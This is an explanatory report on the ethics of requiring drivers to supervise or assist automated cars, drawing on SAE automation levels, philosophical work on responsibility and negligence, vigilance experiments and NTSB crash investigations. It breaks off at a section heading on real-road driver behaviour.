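# The ethics of asking drivers to help highly automated cars in mixed traffic

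## Why automated cars in mixed traffic may need a driver's help

In an automated car, computers do some or all of the driving, using data from cameras, radar and other sensors to steer, accelerate and brake. In mixed traffic, these cars share the road with cyclists, pedestrians and cars driven by people. This is hard for software because people bend rules, wave each other through and change their minds. A system that copes well with an orderly motorway can do badly at a busy junction. One response is to keep a person in the driving seat to do some of the work, such as watching the road, taking the wheel when the car signals, or making a decision that the software makes badly.

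The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids discussed this arrangement in a paper published online in 2018 and in a journal volume in 2020. They asked which of these jobs it is fair to give an ordinary driver. Answering that takes some knowledge of what people already have to do in automated cars and why the cars might need help.

### What each level asks of the person in the seat

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels. SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first issued the scheme in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles that designers expect the human and the system to play.

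| Level | SAE's name | What the car does | What the person in the driving seat must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Gives warnings or steps in for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and act whenever safety requires it |
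| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving within set conditions | Stay available and take over when the car asks |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving within set conditions, with no human in reserve | Nothing |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

The important dividing line is between Levels 2 and 3. In a chart for the public, SAE International (2022) says that people are driving whenever a feature at Level 2 or below is on, even if their feet are off the pedals, and are not driving when a feature at Level 3 or above is on, even if they are in the driver's seat. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes the driver's job at Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" in its *Levels of Automation*.

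General Motors' Super Cruise is a typical Level 2 system, which makers and regulators usually call driver assistance. According to InsideEVs' *Cadillac Is Bringing GM’s Super Cruise Hands-Free Driving System To Europe*, it keeps the car in its lane and at a proper distance from the car ahead, at up to 130 kilometres per hour, while the driver's hands are off the wheel. A monitoring system checks that the driver is alert. Someone who spends half a minute reading messages with Super Cruise on has failed to supervise the car properly. With a Level 3 system, the same person may read the messages but must put the phone down and drive when the car signals. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is one of the few Level 3 systems that private buyers could get. According to S&P Global, such systems until recently worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. If a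 Level 3 driver ignores the signal, the car may have a last resort, such as stopping in its lane. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe state by itself, because its designers don't rely on anyone in the seat to take over.

A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car as a whole. One car can offer features at different levels, so a person's job may change in the middle of a trip. The level also reflects the role that the designers intend, whatever the person actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car in front, and then stops watching the road. That person still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". The standard is meant to be descriptive and sets no norms. Calling a system Level 2 therefore specifies who is supposed to watch the road, but it isn't evidence that people can keep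 watching it for an hour at a stretch.

The phrase "highly automated" does not refer to a fixed level on this scale. In SAE's standard, high automation is Level 4 alone. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview*, a fact sheet on US federal policy, used "highly automated" for any vehicle that can take full control in at least some circumstances, which includes Level 3. Police Chief Magazine's *Jurisdictional Guidelines for the Safe Testing and Deployment of Highly Automated Vehicles* applies the phrase to Levels 3 to 5, and S&P Global applies it to Level 3. Nyholm and Smids use it more loosely still, for cars that do most or all of the driving but may need a human for part of it. Their sense suits a discussion of what the human should do. But readers need to check which level each author means, since a highly automated car may need a standby driver in one text and no driver in another.

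Most of the automation on the road in late 2026 needs a supervising driver. In China, 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars had Level 2 functions by July, according to an official quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its Full Self-Driving software in the third quarter, by the company's figures in Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026), and the version available to owners still needs a human behind the wheel, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). General Motors' chief executive spoke in October of a million cars with Super Cruise, as reported in Observer's *Mary Barra Pushes GM into A.I. and Autonomous Driving* (2026); InsideEVs puts the North American total at about 750,000. Cars that let the driver look away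 are rare. Only a few makers have offered them, mostly for small areas and low speeds, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026), and BMW is now withdrawing its system. China's first two Level 3 models are allowed to use Level 3 only on designated roads, one at up to 50 kilometres per hour and the other at up to 80, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system*. Robotaxis carry passengers with no driver. Waymo, the largest American operator, has roughly 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf (2026), *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state regulator's data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Tesla has begun inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab,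 which has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, but wider use depends on regulators, according to Mint's *Tesla's $29,990 Cybercab orders open for select buyers* (2026).

### Why automated cars and human drivers misread each other

Suppose an automated car is waiting to join a main road, with an ordinary car behind it. A gap opens in the traffic that most local drivers would take. The driver behind sees it, assumes the automated car is going, eases off the brake and looks up the road for the next opening. But the automated car has not moved, because the gap was smaller than the margin its software requires, and the second car rolls into its bumper. The collision happened even though the software worked as designed and the driver behind did what had worked at junctions for years.

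Most early crashes involving automated vehicles were minor collisions in which a conventional car ran into the back of a slow-moving automated one. Just under 20 crashes involving automated vehicles happened in 2015. Few did much damage, and most observers blamed human error. They may well be right in a case like the one at the junction, since a driver should look ahead before moving off. But blaming the driver does little for safety if thousands of others have the same habit. The crashes of 2016 were more serious. In February a Google test car hit a bus, and Google accepted responsibility for a collision for the first time. In May a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a truck that the car's sensors had not detected, and a person died.

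Nyholm and Smids attribute the problem partly to differences in driving style. Engineers design automated cars to optimise, which means reaching the destination as safely as they can while saving fuel and avoiding congestion. Such a car accelerates gently, brakes early, stays behind a cyclist for longer before overtaking, keeps to the speed limit and stops completely at every stop sign. Human drivers *satisfice*, which in decision theory means settling for what is good enough. They reach their destination, but they speed a little, follow too closely, brake late and treat many rules as optional.

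Differences in driving style would matter less if automated cars and human drivers could predict each other. The software has to predict human drivers from outward signs, such as a car's speed, acceleration, position and direction. The traffic psychologists Roald van Loon and Marieke Martens, on whose work Nyholm and Smids draw, pointed out in 2015 that researchers did not yet know which values of those signs indicate safe behaviour and which indicate danger. Automated cars can in principle exchange data with each other by radio, but human drivers cannot. Conventional cars could partly fix this by monitoring their drivers and transmitting predictions of what they are about to do. This should help by giving the automated car a second estimate in addition to its own, though both would still be based on the driver's outward behaviour.

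Human drivers have a different problem, because they predict from habit. Years of driving among other people have taught them what a car at a junction is likely to do, and when habit fails they can make eye contact, wave or flash their headlights. Neither these habits nor these signals work with a car under software control. Drivers in mixed traffic therefore need a second set of expectations, which Nyholm and Smids regard as a heavy mental load. They may need more than two sets, because makers tune their systems differently and it is hard to tell from behind whether the car in front has an attentive supervisor who could press the accelerator, a passenger reading a book, or nobody in it.

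Pedestrians and cyclists add to the difficulty. They move more freely than cars do, and people who cross away from a marked crossing judge by small cues whether an approaching car will slow down. A pedestrian who wrongly assumes that an automated car will stop may be badly hurt. Pedestrians may also realize that the software always gives way and start stepping out at will. Better prediction would not solve this second problem, because it doesn't arise from a misunderstanding.

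This account is partly out of date, because Nyholm and Smids were writing about cars programmed to follow the traffic rules strictly. Some makers have since moved to "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network learns to drive from recordings of driving; S&P Global names version 12 of Tesla's software as an early example. A network that learns from people may well pick up some of their laxness about the rules, so not every automated car can be assumed to follow them strictly. Prediction probably remains difficult, though. A learned driving style that varies between makers and software updates could even be harder for other road users to anticipate than a rigid one.

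Nyholm and Smids argue that the problems of mixed traffic matter even if they will end once every car drives itself, because the transition will be long and people will be at risk throughout it. They add that full automation of every car is not certain. Traffic may instead settle into a lasting mix of cars with different levels of automation.

### Three remedies

The remedy that attracted most attention in the 2010s was to make automated cars drive more like people. At the junction, the software would accept the smaller gap. A consultant to the Dutch infrastructure ministry's automated-vehicle initiative proposed "naughty software" that would break rules where people commonly break them. The engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton argued similarly that human drivers do not treat traffic rules as absolute, and that cars that do will not fit into human traffic or be accepted by other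 drivers. But Raj Rajkumar, who led the automated-driving laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, said that his team had debated the idea and decided to keep its test cars within the law. The main ethical worry is that the software would copy common but wrong conduct, especially speeding. Programmers would also decide which laws cars may break, a choice that belongs to legislators.

The opposite remedy is to make human driving more robotic. Governments could require speed limiters in conventional cars, or alcohol interlocks, which keep a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. A collision warning in the second car at the junction might have prevented the collision. Such devices raise worries about freedom and dignity because they take away drivers' choice of whether to obey the law. One Canadian truck driver went to court on those grounds to challenge an order to use a speed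 limiter. Nyholm and Smids think this objection is weaker than it first appears, because nobody has a legal or moral freedom to drive dangerously.

The remaining remedy on Nyholm and Smids's list is to involve the human driver. The person in the automated car sees the gap and the impatient driver behind, and tells the car to go. They take the idea from David Mindell, a historian of automation, who argued that complete automation need not be the ideal for every driving problem. If it would sometimes help for a car to behave as a person would, the simplest method may be to let the person inside decide, and that person can then answer for the decision. The ethical worry is that most drivers may not be able to manage this task, in which case it would be wrong to ask it of them.

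The rest of this report is about this second remedy, which covers very different jobs. Telling a hesitant car to pull out is very easy for a competent driver. Spotting a truck that the sensors have missed, after forty minutes without having to help the car, is much harder. Buyers of Level 2 cars have already taken on the harder job. They are there mainly to catch the system's mistakes, and much less to smooth its interactions with other road users, which is the reason Nyholm and Smids had in mind.

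## When a duty to help asks too much

Nyholm and Smids's worry about involving the driver rests on a principle that philosophers shorten to "ought implies can". It is the first premise of their argument, which can be set out in steps:

1. A person has a duty to do something only if that person is able to do it.
2. Some ways of helping an automated car are beyond most drivers.
3. So it is wrong to impose those tasks on drivers as duties.

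The conclusion goes a little further than the premises. If most drivers cannot do a task, they have no real duty to do it, even if the owner's manual requires it. But a rule that nobody can keep might be merely pointless. To call it wrong, one has to show that it harms somebody. It harms drivers if courts and newspapers blame them for failures they could not prevent. It harms pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists if a regulator allows a car onto the road, wrongly believing that its driver can catch its mistakes. Most of the philosophical writing is about blame, but the danger to other road users would remain even if nobody blamed drivers.

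Philosophers also dispute the principle that "ought" implies "can". *Vigilance and Control*, Murray and Vargas's article on responsibility for lapses of attention, cites a 2016 paper by Henne and colleagues titled *An empirical refutation of 'ought' implies 'can'*. Murray and Vargas rely on a narrower principle, that people are blameworthy for something only if they could have avoided it. This is enough for the argument about drivers, at least where the complaint is about blame. Perhaps a man who has gambled away a loan still ought to repay it although he can't, but it is much harder to believe that a driver deserves blame for missing a truck she could not have noticed.

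In the second premise, "able" should mean able to keep watch reliably over a whole trip. Nearly anyone can watch a road properly for a minute, but the same person may be unable to do it for an hour. After a crash, a prosecutor can always truthfully say that the driver could have looked at the moment that mattered, because she could have looked at any given moment. But if the task is too hard, she could not have kept watching for the whole hour. She was bound to lapse at some point, and it was bad luck that she did so when a truck came.

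### Too hard or too costly

People may call a task too demanding because nobody can do it reliably, however hard they try, or because it imposes a burden that nobody should have to bear. Noticing within a second that the software has missed a truck may be too demanding in the first sense. Keeping both hands hovering over a wheel that turns by itself for a four-hour motorway journey may be possible, but it is exhausting and removes most of the point of having the system.

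A duty to help should take account of the burden it puts on drivers. According to Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, lists three main factors for deciding whether someone has taken reasonable care: the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of the precautions that would reduce it. Since car crashes kill people, drivers have to accept a substantial burden. But as long as the car has a steering wheel and they can easily switch the automation off and drive, supervising it can't be much more burdensome than ordinary driving.

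A lack of ability is a different problem from tedium, because no benefit to pedestrians, however large, can enable a driver to see what he cannot see. Researchers can measure whether drivers notice hazards in time, but they cannot determine by measurement how much tedium a driver ought to accept.

Philosophers often combine the two complaints, sometimes on purpose. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) excuse a wrongdoer who acted under a threat that was more than a person "could or should be expected to resist", a phrase that covers both inability and excessive burden. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that people are responsible for slips only within their "domain of secure competence". Greenberg's *But What Does that Say About Me?* explains this domain as the actions a person can perform easily and without excessive effort. If a driver needed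 superhuman effort to remember to check his brakes, perhaps because of early dementia, he would not be responsible for forgetting. Combining the complaints makes some sense, since people will eventually fail at a task that takes more and more effort. Still, the case against asking drivers to help rests mainly on ability. The complaint about burden is weaker by itself, given what is at stake on the road.

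### When a duty to intervene lapses

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) give the fullest version of the ability argument in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They asked who should be responsible for crashes of fully autonomous cars, which they assumed would crash less than the average driver does. One candidate was the person inside, who would have a duty to watch the road and intervene when necessary to prevent an accident, and would be liable for failing to do so.

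Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not reject this duty outright. If automation reduced accidents by 15 per cent, and an attentive user would lower the death rate by another 15 per cent, users would seem to have a moral obligation to watch for failures. The obligation would cover only dangers that they could reasonably be expected to anticipate and react to in time. It would have drawbacks for buyers, who could not nap, ride home drunk, or send the car to find parking. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not think these losses matter much ethically. They even think the duty has an advantage as an interim arrangement, because it would let the technology develop in stages.

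In 2014 they doubted that a user could in fact intervene, though they call this only an educated guess about an empirical question. Accidents are hard to foresee, and harder still without a visibly tired or angry driver to alert others. The user would have to recognise a situation that the car could not handle in time to act. He might also grab the wheel when the car was coping well and cause a crash. As the software improves, such mistaken interventions could come to outnumber the useful ones.

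They also doubted that people could stay attentive. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If an automated car did better, its user might be watching for an event that happened about once every two million kilometres. At an average of 50 kilometres per hour, that is 40,000 hours, or nearly fourteen years of driving eight hours every day. This figure probably overstates how long the user would wait, because it leaves out minor collisions and near misses, in which the user would also have reason to act. It also assumes a car that drives better than people do, and a Level 2 car presumably needs correcting far more often. The argument therefore gets stronger as cars improve, because a supervisor who is rarely needed is less likely to be ready.

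Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accepted that drivers could foresee trouble if the car gave them timely warning, but thought this unrealistic for cars that drove as safely as the average person. Carmakers have since built Level 3 systems around such a warning, the takeover request, so for these cars the question is how much time the warning gives drivers and what they can do in that time.

The duty to intervene lapses if it becomes clear that people typically lack the reaction speed and attention span to do so. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin base this on the work of the criminal law theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who argued in 2011 that official moral condemnation is subject to a *truth constraint*. The state should call conduct wrongful, or a person a culpable wrongdoer, only when that is true, and people have a moral right that the state not censure them falsely. A state that convicts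 someone who has done nothing culpable tells the public a falsehood about that person, which Simester and von Hirsch call moral defamation.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin apply this argument to drivers and extend it from deliberate crimes to harm caused by carelessness. When the state holds a user responsible for breaching the duty, it declares that her inattention allowed somebody to die. If she never had a real chance to prevent the death, that accusation is false, and the state's authority makes it worse. The argument is appealing because it does not depend on the size of the penalty, since even a fine of one euro would carry the false accusation.

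The argument depends on someone being accused. An order to pay compensation need not accuse anyone, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that users might pay collectively for crashes they could not have prevented. The argument also applies more directly to blame than to the duty. A car maker could still tell drivers to watch the road, even if courts declined to condemn drivers for missing what they could not have seen.

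That distinction helps with a tension in Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's position. They call the duty legitimate as long as it reduces accidents compared with automation alone, and indefensible once people cannot intervene effectively. Suppose that supervising drivers prevent one in seven of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, and that no ordinary person could have reacted in time to prevent the other six. The duty then saves lives, yet in most cases the driver has no chance of preventing the crash. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin partly answer this by saying that a driver should not be responsible if he had no real chance of preventing the accident, "either in the particular case at hand or in principle". The state could therefore keep the duty, provided that courts judge each crash separately by what the driver could have done. Courts would find it hard to judge drivers this way, and newspapers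 and bereaved families would find it harder.

Someone who must be ready to take the wheel has to be able to drive, so the duty also excludes blind people, many disabled people and some elderly people, who would benefit most from a car that drives itself. The complaint about defamation doesn't apply to them, because nobody blames them for anything. As long as human intervention saves lives, it seems fair to reply that the duty leaves them no worse off than before, since they couldn't drive ordinary cars either. That reply fails once drivers can no longer intervene usefully, because the rule then keeps blind people out of the car for the sake of a safeguard that doesn't exist.

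Nyholm and Smids broadly agree with these worries but warn against drawing too much from them. Taking over in an emergency is only one of many kinds of help. A driver who tells a hesitant car to pull out at a junction has plenty of time, and if she does nothing, the car waits. They propose first identifying what a given arrangement requires of the human, then assessing whether most operators could do it. (A later section covers what share of drivers has to succeed.) This is sound advice, though their summary makes Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin sound more definite than they were. Nyholm and Smids attribute to them the view that people cannot react quickly enough, but the 2014 article puts as much weight on foresight and concentration as on speed, and makes its final verdict depend on the data.

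### Who is to blame for not noticing

Supervising drivers typically fail by not noticing something, and philosophers have long disputed whether anyone deserves blame for that. Volitionism holds that blame requires awareness of wrongdoing. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains, accepting this view would mean revising most of our ordinary judgments of blame. Volitionism would clear the inattentive supervisor of blame, at least for the lapse itself. But it would equally clear the driver of an ordinary car who didn't think to look before turning, so it doesn't help us decide what is special about automation.

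The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought people could justly be punished for negligence, but only if they had normal capacities, physical and mental, for doing what the law requires, and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". *Punishment for Negligence* (Brady, 1972) retells his example of a railway signalman who goes off to play cards and forgets about the 10:15 train. The signalman gave no thought to the consequences, but he had normal powers of memory, observation and intelligence, so there is no reason to say that he could not help it.

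Hart divided the inquiry into two questions. Did the accused fail to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken in the circumstances? Could the accused, with his or her own capacities, have taken them? A court that skips the second question will convict some people who could not have met the standard.

For automated cars, it matters both whether a driver did worse than a reasonable person would have and whether that driver could have done better. Suppose most people can resume driving ten seconds after a signal, but an eighty-year-old with slow reactions needs fifteen. She falls short of the reasonable driver but may have an excuse, because she could not have done better. Now suppose a driver misses a truck that hardly anybody could have noticed. He did no worse than a reasonable person would have, so the case against him should fail at once. But it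 will fail only if the court asks what reasonable people actually manage. If the court instead applies a rule that drivers must watch the road at all times, it will find a breach in every crash.

Building on Hart, Brink and Nelkin argue that a person is responsible only if she can recognise what she ought to do and act on it, and her situation leaves her room to use those abilities. They think both requirements express one value, the fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. Their usual example of a situation that removes this opportunity is a threat, as when robbers force somebody to drive the getaway car. The idea extends fairly naturally to a dull hour in an automated car, even though nobody is threatening the driver. A sober and conscientious driver with good eyesight has all the abilities she needs. But if the car gives her nothing to do for forty minutes and then one second to act, she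 may have had no fair opportunity to use them, in which case the fault lies in the situation that engineers designed.

Brink and Nelkin also allow that ability and situation may interact. Teenagers are worse than adults at resisting peer pressure, so the same pressure may excuse a teenager but not an adult. Similarly, a time budget that is fair to a practised driver may be unfair to a novice.

Murray and Vargas address lapses of attention directly. They define vigilance as the capacity to become aware, at the time, of considerations that bear on what one should do. In their main example, Randy has promised a friend to buy bourbon on the way to work, but he starts thinking about a paper he is writing and forgets to stop at the shop. He is to blame because he had the capacity to remember, the reason for stopping was accessible to him, and it was reasonable to expect him to remember. By contrast,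 Faye, who is broke, walks past a shop where she would have won a large cash prize as the millionth customer. She could easily have gone in, but nothing around her gave her any reason to, so nobody can blame her for failing to win.

A supervisor who is reading messages while a truck crosses the road ahead resembles Randy. But even an attentive supervisor can be closer to Faye's position. She sees the truck but doesn't know that the car's sensors have missed it. For all she can tell, the car is about to brake, as it has for many other trucks, and by the time it is obvious that it won't, it may be too late. She fails because she lacks information as much as because she lacks attention, and watching the road more closely would not have helped.

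Murray and Vargas describe two circumstances in which a demand is unreasonable. A person may have good grounds for refusing the role, like a hopeless navigator whose friends expect him to guide them round a foreign city. Or the circumstances may systematically defeat a competence the person has, as when a good navigator believes he is in Brussels but is in Amsterdam. Supervising an automated car could well be a case of the second kind. A driving licence is evidence of a real skill, but the circumstances of supervision may keep defeating that skill.

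A false belief about the car may also excuse a driver. Some drivers think that a Level 2 system needs no watching, and how far this excuses them is contested. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that David Brink's version of fair opportunity cannot account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. The source of the belief seems to matter, since a driver who picked it up from the maker's advertising has a better excuse than one who clicked through the warnings.

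All these accounts depend on what the driver could have done, which crash statistics don't establish. Murray and Vargas point out that an author who is almost certain to miss a deadline may still be able to meet it. Similarly, a survey may find that most drivers look at their phones instead of the road without showing that they are unable to watch it. One possible test of ability is what people manage under extreme pressure. The legal scholar Stephen Morse argued that addicts can resist their cravings, since they would do so with a gun to the head. Brink and Nelkin reject this test. They would excuse someone with a paralysing fear of public places for staying home, even if she would leave to escape death. By the same reasoning, a driver's ability to stay alert for two hours at gunpoint tells us little about what to expect on the way home from work.

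Hart suggested more ordinary evidence, such as how a person has behaved before and how they have responded to instruction or punishment. By this standard, the evidence that drivers are unable to supervise a car is strong if they still fail at a high rate when they understand the task, have practised it and are trying, and weak if a reminder is enough to correct the failure.

Ability may not be enough for blame either. Greenberg objects that Hart never explains why failing to use a capacity reflects badly on a person, and proposes that a lapse is culpable only if it also shows ill will or too little concern for others. A man who watches a film while his Level 2 car drives through a town shows too little concern for the people in the street. A woman whose mind wanders for three seconds near the end of a long and careful drive probably doesn't, even if she could have paid attention. If Greenberg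 is right, fewer supervising drivers deserve blame than Hart's two questions suggest.

### Objections and replies

Nobody has to buy an automated car or switch the automation on. A driver who can't supervise the system can drive by hand, so he can always fulfil a duty to *supervise properly or leave the system off*. This is a good objection because it relies on a choice the driver could make, so it is consistent with "ought implies can". The law has precedents for this, such as the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, which denies the excuse of duress to people who were responsible for getting into the situation. Philosophers also speak of tracing a lapse back to an earlier choice, as when a drunk driver is responsible for deciding to drink.

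But tracing seems fair only if the driver could have foreseen the lapse when making the choice. A man who has twice nodded off behind an automated wheel and switches the system on again has little ground for complaint. Most buyers have had no such warning. A regulator has allowed the system on the road, its maker has told them that a driver can supervise it, and they cannot check this before they try. If most people cannot supervise it, the objection becomes an argument for taking the system off the road, because hardly anyone can meet the condition for using it. The truth constraint also applies to the wording of the charge. A driver who should have left the system off is guilty of switching it on, but it is still false to say that he could have seen the truck. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin add that everyone who uses such a car takes the same risk as the unlucky person whose car crashes, so the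 choice to use it cannot justify singling that person out. The driver's choice also does not help the cyclist, who had no part in it.

Another objection is that driving by hand demands attention too. Hart's example of a careless motorist, which Brady quotes, is a man who drives with an arm round his girlfriend's neck and gazes into her eyes instead of at the road. Nobody thinks the duty to watch the road asks too much of him, so it is unclear why it should ask too much once the car is steering.

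The duties have the same wording, but the tasks differ. Someone who is steering has to watch the road, and if he looks away, the car starts to drift, which alerts him. A supervisor whose system is working well gets no such warning and can look away for a long time before anything happens. How much this matters is an empirical question, which the next section takes up. We have never required perfect attention from ordinary drivers, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin remark that most of us have at times failed to pay proper attention at the wheel. If we expect no more of supervisors than of other drivers, we have to allow for the lapses that conscientious supervisors commonly have. If those turn out to be long and frequent, little of the duty will remain.

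Drivers can, however, manage their own tiredness by stopping for coffee, turning off the automation when they notice their thoughts drifting, or refusing to supervise after a night shift. Brink and Nelkin distinguish two ways an alcoholic might deal with his craving: he can conquer it by willpower, or get round it by throwing out the liquor and avoiding his old drinking companions. Similarly, a driver who can't conquer drowsiness may still be able to get round it by planning. Murray and Vargas count notes and phone reminders among the means of staying vigilant, so a person can be at fault for not having used them.

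This reply to the ability argument is partly right. A driver who sets out exhausted is at fault, because she makes that choice while wide awake. The reply is much weaker once the trip is under way. Murray and Vargas define an unwitting omission as one of which the person is unaware at every relevant moment, and a driver whose attention has drifted is often in that state. To notice the problem, she would need the attention she has lost. Cameras that track her eyes could warn her, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin mention such technology, though they found the whole approach questionable and wanted to wait for data. If the only reliable precaution were to pull over every twenty minutes, the objection would shift from drivers' ability to the burden on them. Few people would then bother to use the system, which may be the right result.

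The hardest objection to answer is that a duty can do good even if people often fail to meet it. Drivers who expect punishment may watch the road more than they otherwise would, and if this saves some lives, a little unfairness to the unlucky ones may seem acceptable. Hart took the effect of punishment on careless people seriously. In his example, the motorist, once punished, may approach his car next time "in a very different spirit". The threat makes him exert his faculties but does not enter into his deliberations as a reason, and Hart says it works more like a goad than a guide.

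Punishment can spur a driver to try harder only if he was able to try harder. It may well get a driver who was watching a film to look back at the road, and the state can truthfully blame him. It can't improve a driver who was already trying as hard as he could, though punishing him might frighten others into trying harder. According to Pomona College's *Hart's Combined Theory*, Hart considered a similar point about excuses in general, that people might be more careful if they knew no excuse would save them. He concluded that the case for excuses must rest on justice and not on good consequences, because enforcing the law is fair only if people have an opportunity to avoid punishment. Nayfeld, in *Criminal responsibility*, similarly finds the basis of Hart's rule in liberty and justice, not utility. Brink and Nelkin call it unfair to convict people for breaking standards that they did everything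 in their power to obey.

A strict consequentialist will not accept this and will ask how many lives the unfairness saves. Even on those terms the case for false blame is weak, because governments can get most of the benefit without it. They can tell drivers to watch the road, require cars to check that they do, and punish those who plainly did not try. They would give up the power to convict people who tried and failed, but there is little reason to think that convicting them makes other drivers better at supervising their cars.

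## Watching the road while the car drives

A driver using a Level 2 system has to watch the road for the whole trip in case the car makes a mistake. Psychologists studied this kind of work long before cars could steer themselves. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock face in small steps and report the occasional double step. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the double steps. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

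Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, drew on this research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, and then leave people the parts they could not automate, including checking that the automation works. Yet even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. People also lose skills they don't practise, and they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need the most skill. Most car buyers get hardly any training, yet Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

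A supervising driver has to watch the road and the car, notice an error without a warning from the car, decide that it is an error, and act in time. Drivers fail at each of these steps for different reasons, and some failures are much easier to blame on them than others.

### Watching and noticing

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested for a vigilance decrement, a decline in the ability to detect hazards over time, in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Volunteers spent 40 minutes in a simulated self-driving car, watching for hazards such as cars at junctions that had stopped dangerously far into the road. They detected far fewer hazards late in the drive than at the start, and reacted more slowly to the ones they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

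In a later experiment, the same researchers found that detection declined more when the car did the driving than when people drove manually. This supports the earlier point that steering helps people keep their attention on the road.

The volunteers knew what to look for and had nothing else to do, so they seem to have missed hazards more from inability than from carelessness. Real danger may keep some drivers more alert than a simulator that can't hurt anybody. But errors on real roads are much rarer than the hazards in a 40-minute experiment, which probably makes them harder to catch.

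On real roads, many drivers stop watching by choice. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), separates unintentional disengagement from misuse. Unintentional disengagement includes mind-wandering, which typically happens when the drive has too little to hold a person's attention. Misuse includes texting and watching videos. In an earlier Tesla crash at Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. He could have put the phone down, as could the test driver in Tempe, Arizona, whose case a later section covers. A driver whose mind wanders while her eyes stay on the road has not made a comparable choice.

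### Deciding that the car is wrong

A driver who sees a hazard still has to work out that the car will not deal with it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars reported three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers also told drivers explicitly about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object.

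Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had expected the car to act. They saw the object but did not understand that they had to respond. The attentive supervisor in the previous section has the same problem when he sees a truck but doesn't know that the sensors have missed it. The experiment is stronger evidence of inability than any survey of phone use, because the drivers who crashed were looking in the right place. But each driver faced only one staged event, on a test track where some may have trusted the researchers to keep them safe, and hitting a garbage bag is not always a mistake.

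A rough calculation shows how little time a driver has to decide whether to intervene. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 kilometres per hour towards a stationary vehicle. If it normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it has to start about 185 metres away. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, can begin as late as 70 metres away. A driver who expects gentle braking has no reason to worry until the car is 185 metres away, and she cannot stop in time once it is closer than 70 metres. The car covers the distance between those points in about three and a half seconds. If she needs a second and a half to move her foot to the brake and press it, she has two seconds to stop trusting the car to brake.

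A driver whose car has stopped correctly a thousand times has good reason to expect it to stop again, though researchers often call this belief overtrust, which suggests that she has been foolish.

Makers can also leave drivers without the information they need. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles. Ford had designed the cars' adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles per hour (105 kilometres per hour), because false detections would cause sudden braking in fast traffic. Ford warned in the owner's manual that the system was not for avoiding collisions but did not mention this limit, so an owner who had read every page could still have expected the car to brake.

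In one of these crashes, in San Antonio, Texas, the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary Honda, much as in the Volvo experiment, but the Ford's driver was looking mainly at the navigation screen. In the other, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using her phone, and travelling at about 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone. Neither driver braked or steered. These crashes don't show that a sober, attentive driver would also have failed, although Ford's design would have made the task harder for that driver too.

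### What drivers do on real roads

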